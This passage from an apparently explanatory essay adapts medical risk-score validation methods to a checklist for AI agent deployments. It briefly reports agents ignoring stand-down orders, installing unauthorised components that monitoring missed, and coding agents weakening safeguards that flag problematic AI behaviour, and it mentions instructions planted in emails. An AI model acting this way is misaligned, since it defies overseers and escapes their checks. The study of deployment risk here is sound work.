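Monitoring is the item for which it is least clear whether it predicts more or fewer failures. In Yan's 30 episodes, no user reported noticing the problem before the agent acted, and 16 noticed only after the damage. At the university lab, a second AI agent found one unauthorised program during a routine review the next day but missed the 107 components and the damaged list of skills. A fuller investigation found those days later. Monitoring seems to limit harm more reliably than it prevents it, and, like code review, it may also increase the number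 of problems reported.

The cases also suggest adding an item for whether any important limit on the agent exists only as a written instruction. The Replit agent had been told not to make changes, and the lab's agent had acknowledged the order to stand down. Zhong and colleagues found that agents ignored or lost track of instructions in 56 of their 290 reports. The retailer could score a point if its refund agent's instructions set a maximum payment but the payment system would accept a larger one. Many agents that cause no trouble probably rely on written instructions too, so this item would need the same comparison with sound deployments as the other eight.

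## How a tally for agents could be validated

The refund agent's checklist has plausible items, but nobody has compared how often failing and sound deployments get points for them. Medical researchers have a standard way to test such a list. They choose the items and points (*derivation*), check the score on similar patients from the same source (*internal validation*), and then try it unchanged on patients from another place or time (*external validation*). Finally, an *impact study* tests whether doctors who use the score make better decisions. CURB-65, a score for people admitted to hospital with pneumonia, is a useful example because it gives every item one point.

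### How researchers built CURB-65

CURB-65 gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. The first four items came from an older rule. To find other predictors, the developers combined the records of 1,068 patients in the UK, New Zealand and the Netherlands, 9% of whom died within 30 days, and ran regressions on 821 of them. Age and low albumin, a blood protein, both helped predict death beyond the older rule. Albumin was if anything the stronger predictor, but the developers left it out because many hospitals couldn't routinely measure it at admission. They also treated low blood pressure as a single item, because 28 of the 29 patients with low systolic pressure had low diastolic pressure too.

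An agent checklist needs similar pruning. A question that nobody can answer before launch is no use, even if the answer would predict failure well. If nearly every agent that can send money can also change live data, those two items should probably count as one point.

The developers then tried the score on the remaining 247 patients and found a similar pattern. This was an easy test, since these patients came from the same hospitals in the same years as the others. It was also small, because at the overall death rate only about 22 of them would have died.

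Data were even scarcer at the top of the scale. In the derivation group, 40% of patients with four points died, but only one of the seven with five points did. A company would likewise have few deployments that score eight, so it would do better to quote one incident rate for scores from six to eight. CURB-65's developers grouped their scores this way and found that fewer than 2% of patients with zero or one point died, compared with 9% of those with two and more than 19% of those with three or more.

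### How scores perform on new patients

Simple rules often perform worse outside the hospital where they were developed. *Risk Prediction Models for Mortality in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* gives figures for two predecessors of CURB-65. A British Thoracic Society rule flagged 87.5% of the patients who died in the group used to develop it, and 70% in a later group of 245 patients. The four-item rule that CURB-65 extended flagged 95% of those who died among its original 255 patients, and 75% among the 821 patients used to derive CURB-65.

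The Pneumonia Severity Index (PSI), a well-known alternative to CURB-65, uses 20 inputs with unequal points and was developed from the records of 14,199 patients. Comparisons of the two are among the closest medical evidence on what is lost by using a short tally.

| Patients | AUC of CURB-65 | AUC of PSI |
|---|---|---|
| 315 with pneumonia caught in the community | .79 | .82 |
| 320 with pneumonia caught in the community | .79 | .84 |
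| Pooled studies of pneumonia linked to healthcare | .67 | .70 |

The first row comes from *Protein C activity as a potential prognostic factor for nursing home-acquired pneumonia*, the second from *CURB-65 for community-acquired pneumonia severity using severity index* (Tagore, Kanjolia and colleagues, 2026), and the third from *Utility of pneumonia severity assessment tools for mortality prediction in healthcare-associated pneumonia*. Dropping 15 inputs and all the unequal weights lowered AUC by .03 to .05, and in the pooled studies the difference could be due to chance. AUC fell by more than that for both scores when they were used on a different kind of patient.

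Newer, more complex models have the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia* describes a neural network that analyzes chest X-rays and was developed with data from 7,105 patients. It predicted deaths better than CURB-65 among later patients, but its predicted risks didn't match the death rates well in external tests. Another model performed better than CURB-65 but not better than PSI.

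A threshold can also perform very differently in a new setting. In the pooled healthcare studies, 63% of patients who died had a CURB-65 score of three or more, and 63% of survivors scored below three. *Validity of Pneumonia Severity Assessment Scores in Africa and South Asia* reports 70% and 90% for the same threshold, although the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 94%.

The nursing-home study found no significant difference in CURB-65 scores between residents who died and those who survived. Only 12 of the 75 residents died, so it could have missed a real difference. But nearly all nursing-home residents are over 65 and many are confused, so two of the five items probably don't help doctors much in identifying which residents are at risk. An agent checklist could lose accuracy in the same way if a company used it only for customer-service agents.

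Other medical scores show that ranking and calibration can fail separately. In *Validity of the models predicting 10-year risk of cardiovascular diseases in Asia*, a heart-disease model from Framingham in the United States ranked people fairly well, with AUCs of .75 for men and .80 for women. Yet men had only 18% of the heart disease the model predicted for them, and women had 25%. A European model in the same review predicted about the right number of events. Ranking can also worsen. In *Diagnostic models of the pre-test probability of stable coronary artery disease*, the AUCs of the four models with more than one external test tended to decline over time, from .87 to .63. AgentScore's checklist for cystic fibrosis, described earlier, also ranked patients only weakly in a second country.

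### A study of the eight items

Part of this process is unnecessary for the refund checklist because it has no fitted weights, so the first study can test the tally directly. Only the incident rate for each score has to come from data.

Before the study starts, the researchers should write down the eight questions, the evidence each answer requires, the definition of an incident, the threshold of five and the one-year follow-up period. Otherwise, they could later drop an item or redefine an incident to suit the results. They should then enrol every deployment that the participating companies propose, not only the ones that look interesting or later go wrong.

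Two reviewers score each deployment from the same documents without conferring, because reviewers often disagree about whether a safeguard really exists. A third reviewer settles any differences. Whoever later decides whether an event counts as an incident shouldn't know the tally.

An expert would read the same documents and write down a probability of failure, such as 4%, before seeing the tally. For half of the deployments, chosen at random, the expert would also spend a day testing the agent. The researchers could then see whether experts predict failure better than the tally only when they have tested the agent themselves, as the comparison with doctors suggests they might.

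The fitted model needs past outcomes, so the researchers estimate its weights from deployments that launch in the first year and test it on those that launch in the second. They also use the first year to attach an incident rate to each tally. If the first year produces 110 incidents, that is about 14 per item, fewer than the 20 to 50 that logistic regression needed to give a stable AUC in van der Ploeg's simulations. Shrinking the weights towards equality would help, but if the fitted model still predicted worse than the tally, that would only show that it does worse with this much data.

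Medicine has detailed standards for reporting and judging such a study. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out what researchers should report about a prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. A companion tool, PROBAST+AI, helps readers judge whether the results are likely to be biased. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* describes PROBAST+AI's 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions cover four areas: participants and data, predictors, outcome, and analysis. A single bad answer is enough to mark a whole area as high-risk, so PROBAST+AI isn't itself a tally.

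Most evidence on agents would rate poorly under PROBAST+AI because the incident registries contain only failures. Medical researchers also often break the rules. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, note that many studies neglect calibration even though the guidelines ask for it.

### Net benefit

The study should compare the tally, the expert and the fitted model by AUC and calibration, but neither measure takes account of what mistakes cost. *Net benefit* does. It gives credit for correct flags and subtracts something for false alarms:

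net benefit = correct flags / N − (false alarms / N) × z / (1 − z)

Here N is the number of deployments and z is the risk at which a deeper review is just worth its cost. Suppose a deeper review always prevents the incident, and an incident costs as much as 20 reviews. Then z is 1/20, and each false alarm cancels 1/19 of a correct flag. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployments, the tally produced 30 correct flags and 190 false alarms, so its net benefit is .030 − .190/19 = .020. The company is as well off as if the tally had produced 20 correct flags and no false alarms.

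Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* that a model also has to beat acting on every case and acting on none, neither of which needs predictions. The table gives net benefit per 1,000 deployments. The expert is the one imagined earlier, who flagged as many deployments as the tally and caught 36 failures.

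| Cost of an incident | Review none | Tally | Expert | Review all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reviews | 0 | −17.5 | −10.0 | −187.5 |
| 10 reviews | 0 | 8.9 | 15.6 | −55.6 |
| 20 reviews | 0 | 20.0 | 26.3 | 0 |
| 50 reviews | 0 | 26.1 | 32.2 | 30.6 |

The tally's AUC is .70 in every row, but the tally is worth using at this threshold only in the middle two. When incidents are cheap, the retailer should skip deeper reviews. When an incident costs as much as 50 reviews, the retailer should review every deployment or lower the tally's threshold, because the 20 failures the tally misses cost more than the reviews it saves. A bank and a small shop could therefore reasonably make opposite decisions about the checklist based on the same study.

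### How many deployments the study needs

An older guide, *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), recommends at least 100 events and ideally 200. If deployments had incidents at the same 2.4% rate as ING's software changes, it would take about 4,200 deployments to observe 100 incidents. If the rate were 10%, it would take 1,000.

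Many medical studies are much smaller. *Prognostic factors and prediction models for hospitalisation and all-cause mortality in adults* lists external tests with only 10 or 11 events for CRB-65, a version of CURB-65 without the blood test. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events, to show how misleading small studies can be. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the tests.

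Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the sample size from the precision that researchers want. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, likewise found tailored calculations based on simulation more reliable than rules of thumb. One of Riley's formulas concerns the ratio of observed to expected incidents. If φ is the base rate, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

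SE = √((1 − φ) / (Nφ))

To know the ratio to within about 20%, 1.96 × SE must be no more than .2. At a base rate of 5%, this takes about 1,800 deployments. The formula for the AUC is longer, but for large studies it is close to

SE = √(A(1 − A) × [(1 − A)/(2 − A) + A/(1 + A)] / (2Nφ(1 − φ)))

where A is the AUC that the researchers expect. With A at .70 and φ at 5%, estimating the AUC to within .05 takes about 2,200 deployments.

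Their third target is the *calibration slope*, which measures whether predicted risks are spread out correctly. A slope below 1 means that the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low. The table gives the results of all three formulas for the tally, rounded to the nearest hundred deployments.

| Base rate | 100 incidents | Observed/expected within about 20% | AUC within .05 | Calibration slope within .15 |
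|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 4,200 | 3,900 | 4,400 | 13,700 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 2,200 | 7,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 1,200 | 3,900 |

The older guide is about right for ranking but much too low for checking predicted risks in detail. The last column assumes that the predicted risks follow bell-shaped curves on the log-odds scale, which Riley and colleagues recommend only as a last resort. A pilot study with a few hundred deployments would better show how tallies are spread.

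The required sample grows quickly as targets get stricter. *P-POSSUM Falls Short* assumes that 2% of patients die after ovarian cancer surgery and aims to estimate the ratio of observed to expected deaths to within about 10%, which requires 18,839 patients.

Comparing the tally with an expert also takes more data than measuring either one. Suppose the expert's true AUC is .75 and the tally's is .70, and the errors in the two estimates correlate at .5. A study of 2,200 deployments would detect the difference only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the study would need roughly 4,500. These totals are all for the test year, so any deployments used to fit weights are additional. Riley and colleagues also advise allowing for missing data. If companies retire a fifth of their agents before the year ends, a study that needs 2,200 complete records should start with 2,750.

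A company that only wants to choose the best policy may not need this much precision. Sadatsafavi and colleagues calculate how much a larger study is expected to improve the decision. In their example, a model for patients with COVID-19, this approach needed considerably fewer patients than measuring calibration precisely.

### Pooling companies and counting near misses

Few companies will launch 2,000 agents in a year, so most would have to pool their records. For the basic analysis, they would need to share only each agent's eight checklist answers, launch date and the dates of any incidents, not design documents or customer data. An insurer or a trade body could collect the records.

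A pooled sample has to be larger than a sample of independent deployments, because deployments in one company share staff, systems and habits. Suppose each company contributes 30 deployments and the outcomes of any two in the same company correlate .02. The required sample then grows by a factor of 1 + 29 × .02, or 1.58. At a 5% base rate, estimating the overall incident rate would take about 2,900 deployments instead of 1,800, or nearly 100 companies instead of about 60.

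Companies also score and report differently, which can distort comparisons between them. The researchers can partly avoid this by comparing failing deployments only with sound ones from the same company, then averaging the results across companies. But if 5% of deployments have an incident in a year, about a fifth of companies with 30 deployments would have none and would contribute nothing.

Another option is to also count near misses, such as a mistaken refund that the bank happens to reject. If 5% of deployments had an incident and another 20% had only a near miss, collecting 100 events would take 400 deployments instead of 2,000.

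This would save a lot of work, but the study would then mostly test whether the tally predicts near misses. Agents with a named person watching them would probably seem riskier, because that person would notice more of their near misses. The researchers should at least report near misses and failures separately and check that each item changes the predicted risk of both in the same direction. If the aim is to learn which items matter, the case-control study described in the last section is often a better way to save work.

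### When acting on a score hides its accuracy

A company that takes its checklist seriously will repair or block the deployments it flags, which prevents some of the incidents that the tally correctly predicted. The table shows this effect for the example of 1,000 deployments, where 30 of the 220 flagged ones would have failed without intervention.

| Share of incidents in flagged deployments that repairs prevent | Incident rate if flagged | Incident rate if not flagged | AUC |
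|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 2.6% | .70 |
| Half | 6.8% | 2.6% | .61 |
| 80% | 2.7% | 2.6% | .51 |
| 90% | 1.4% | 2.6% | .45 |

If repairs prevent 80% of these incidents, a useful tally looks no better than guessing, and at 90% a high score seems to make a deployment safer. A similar effect may explain CURB-65's odd result at the top of its scale. Of the seven patients with five points, one died and three survived after treatment on a ventilator, some of whom might have died without it.

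Researchers can partly solve this problem by keeping two tallies for each deployment, one for the original proposal and one for what goes live. If the careless refund agent starts at eight and the retailer fixes everything it can, the agent launches at three. Its incident record should then be grouped with those of other deployments that launched at three. The first tally is still useful because it shows how much the review changed. Two tallies still don't account for extra attention that the checklist items don't cover, such as a manager reading the logs more often because the first score was alarming.

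Withholding the study's scores from the people who approve launches would address this better. They would make decisions as they do now, while the researchers recorded the tally and waited for the outcomes. Reviewers would still have to speak up if they found an obvious danger, so the scores could never be completely secret.

A company could also launch a random sample of flagged deployments without repairs but with strict limits on losses. Suppose it picks 44 of the 220 flagged deployments and six of them have an incident. Each selected deployment stands for five, so the company would estimate that 30 of the 220 would have failed without repairs. With only six incidents, the true figure could plausibly be from about 11 to 60, so the company would need to repeat this for several years or share the results with others to narrow that range.

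The retailer could cap its agent at €20 per refund and €500 a day, then count each payment the cap blocks as a failure the agent would have caused. The same test would be wrong for an agent that handles medical records, because a leak can't be undone and the patients never agreed to the risk.

### Teams that learn the answers

Once a score decides whether a project goes ahead, teams have a reason to slant their answers. If each of the eight items is present in half of all deployments, independently of the others, 60% of the deployments that reach the threshold of five score exactly five. Those teams could all avoid a deeper review by changing one answer.

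Honest and dishonest changes look the same on the form. A team removes a point by naming a manager to watch the refund agent, whether or not the manager ever watches it. If every team named someone who didn't, the item would stop distinguishing between deployments, but the other items would still rank them. Greater harm would result if mainly the riskiest teams did this, because dangerous deployments would then score as less risky than safer ones.

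If many scores of four appear soon after a company announces a threshold of five, some teams may be giving false answers to stay below it. Others may have made real improvements, so the company has to check. An auditor could re-score a random tenth of deployments (220 in a study of 2,200) from permission settings, test records and access logs, without seeing the original answers. Auditing a larger share of those just below the threshold would also help, because teams there have the most to gain from a false answer.

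The audits would also help the researchers explain a poor result. If the tally predicts incidents well with the auditors' answers but not with the teams' answers, the items are sound and the company needs better evidence for answering them. If it predicts badly with both sets of answers, more auditing won't help.

### Agents that change during the study

A study with two years of launches and a year of follow-up takes three years, and agents can change a great deal in that time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the increase may have come from changes in which tasks researchers gave to agents, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary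 by Task* (2026) explains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

Better agents could raise or lower the incident rate. The refund agent might misread fewer complaints, but the retailer might respond by raising the agent's payment limit and removing the employee who approves each refund. If somebody filled in the checklist again, the tally would reflect the retailer's changes but not the agent's improved reading, so a tally of six might mean a 10% risk one year and a 6% risk the next.

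Safeguards can change after launch too. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour. A checklist completed before launch would still have recorded those safeguards as present.

The simplest remedy is to recalibrate on a schedule. If the tally predicted 50 incidents last year and 30 occurred, the company can multiply every predicted rate by .6 and leave the items unchanged. This estimates only one number, so it needs far less data than refitting eight weights. But a pool of 2,200 deployments with a 5% base rate has about 27 incidents a quarter, and a correction based on so few could easily be 30% to 40% off. Using a year's data would reduce the error to about 20%, but it would mean using older agents to predict newer ones. Yearly recalibration seems a reasonable start, with an earlier check if incidents suddenly rise.

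Recalibration doesn't help if the ranking gets worse. For example, if new models learn to ignore instructions planted in emails, the item on outsiders' content might lose most of its predictive value, and no multiplier would fix that. The companies should recalculate the AUC each year and check whether each item still predicts failure in the expected direction, but they should be slow to drop an item after one unusual year.

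Shorter follow-up would also keep the evidence current. Researchers could re-score an agent whenever its model, tools or permissions change and follow each version for three months. They might then miss failures that take longer to appear, or attribute them to the wrong version. They would also have to treat versions of the same agent as related cases.

### Predicting incidents and preventing them

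A checklist could reduce incidents even if its tally predicts nothing. A team that reads "Has no tested way to undo its actions" may test one. The surgical checklist described at the start, which had no score, was meant to improve care in this way. If every team fixed everything it could, all the refund agents would launch with a tally of three, and nobody could use the tally to rank them.

A tally might also rank deployments well but prevent no failures, because managers ignore it or because the deeper reviews it triggers don't find the faults. CURB-65's developers thought doctors could use the score with some confidence, but said it would take further research to learn whether using it improved patients' outcomes.

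An impact study for agents could randomly assign teams to three groups. The first would go through the company's usual review. The second would answer the eight questions without seeing a total. Teams in the third would answer the questions and see their total, and those with five or more points would get a deeper review. If incidents fell equally in the second and third groups, the benefit would come from answering the questions, and the company could stop counting points. If incidents fell only in the third group, the benefit would come from the total and the reviews it triggers.

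Each group would need about 1,500 deployments to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the incident rate from 5% to 3%, and more if whole teams or companies were assigned together. A difference between the second and third groups would probably be smaller and harder to detect. A company that can't join such a large study could still start with the questions and the repairs, since testing a refund reversal takes little effort. It has much less reason to use the total to decide which deployments can skip a closer review.
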